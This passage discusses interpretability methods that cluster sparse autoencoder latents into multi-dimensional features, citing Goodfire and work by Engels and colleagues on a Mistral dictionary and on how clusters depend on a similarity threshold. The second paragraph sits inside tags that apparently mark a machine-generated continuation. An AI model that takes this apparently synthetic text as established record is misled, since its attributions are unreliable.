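The pipeline needs an SAE dictionary to start from, so it doesn't replace lists of directions. It also has far more relations to consider than entries, since a dictionary of 32,768 latents contains about 537 million pairs. Goodfire doesn't consider such grouping the most efficient method, but says directions remain useful for decomposing activations.

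Groups need checking and labelling too. Engels and colleagues divided a Mistral dictionary into about 2,700 clusters and inspected roughly 2,000 of them by hand, but found no clear multi-dimensional features other than the days and months. The clusters also depended on the threshold for how similar two latents' directions had to be to count as linked. If the threshold was too low, all the latents merged into one cluster, and if it was too high, every latent was on its own. The days of the week appeared only in between, over a fairly wide range. A catalogue of groups should therefore record the threshold used to form each group, just as a catalogue of directions should record the dictionary each entry came from.
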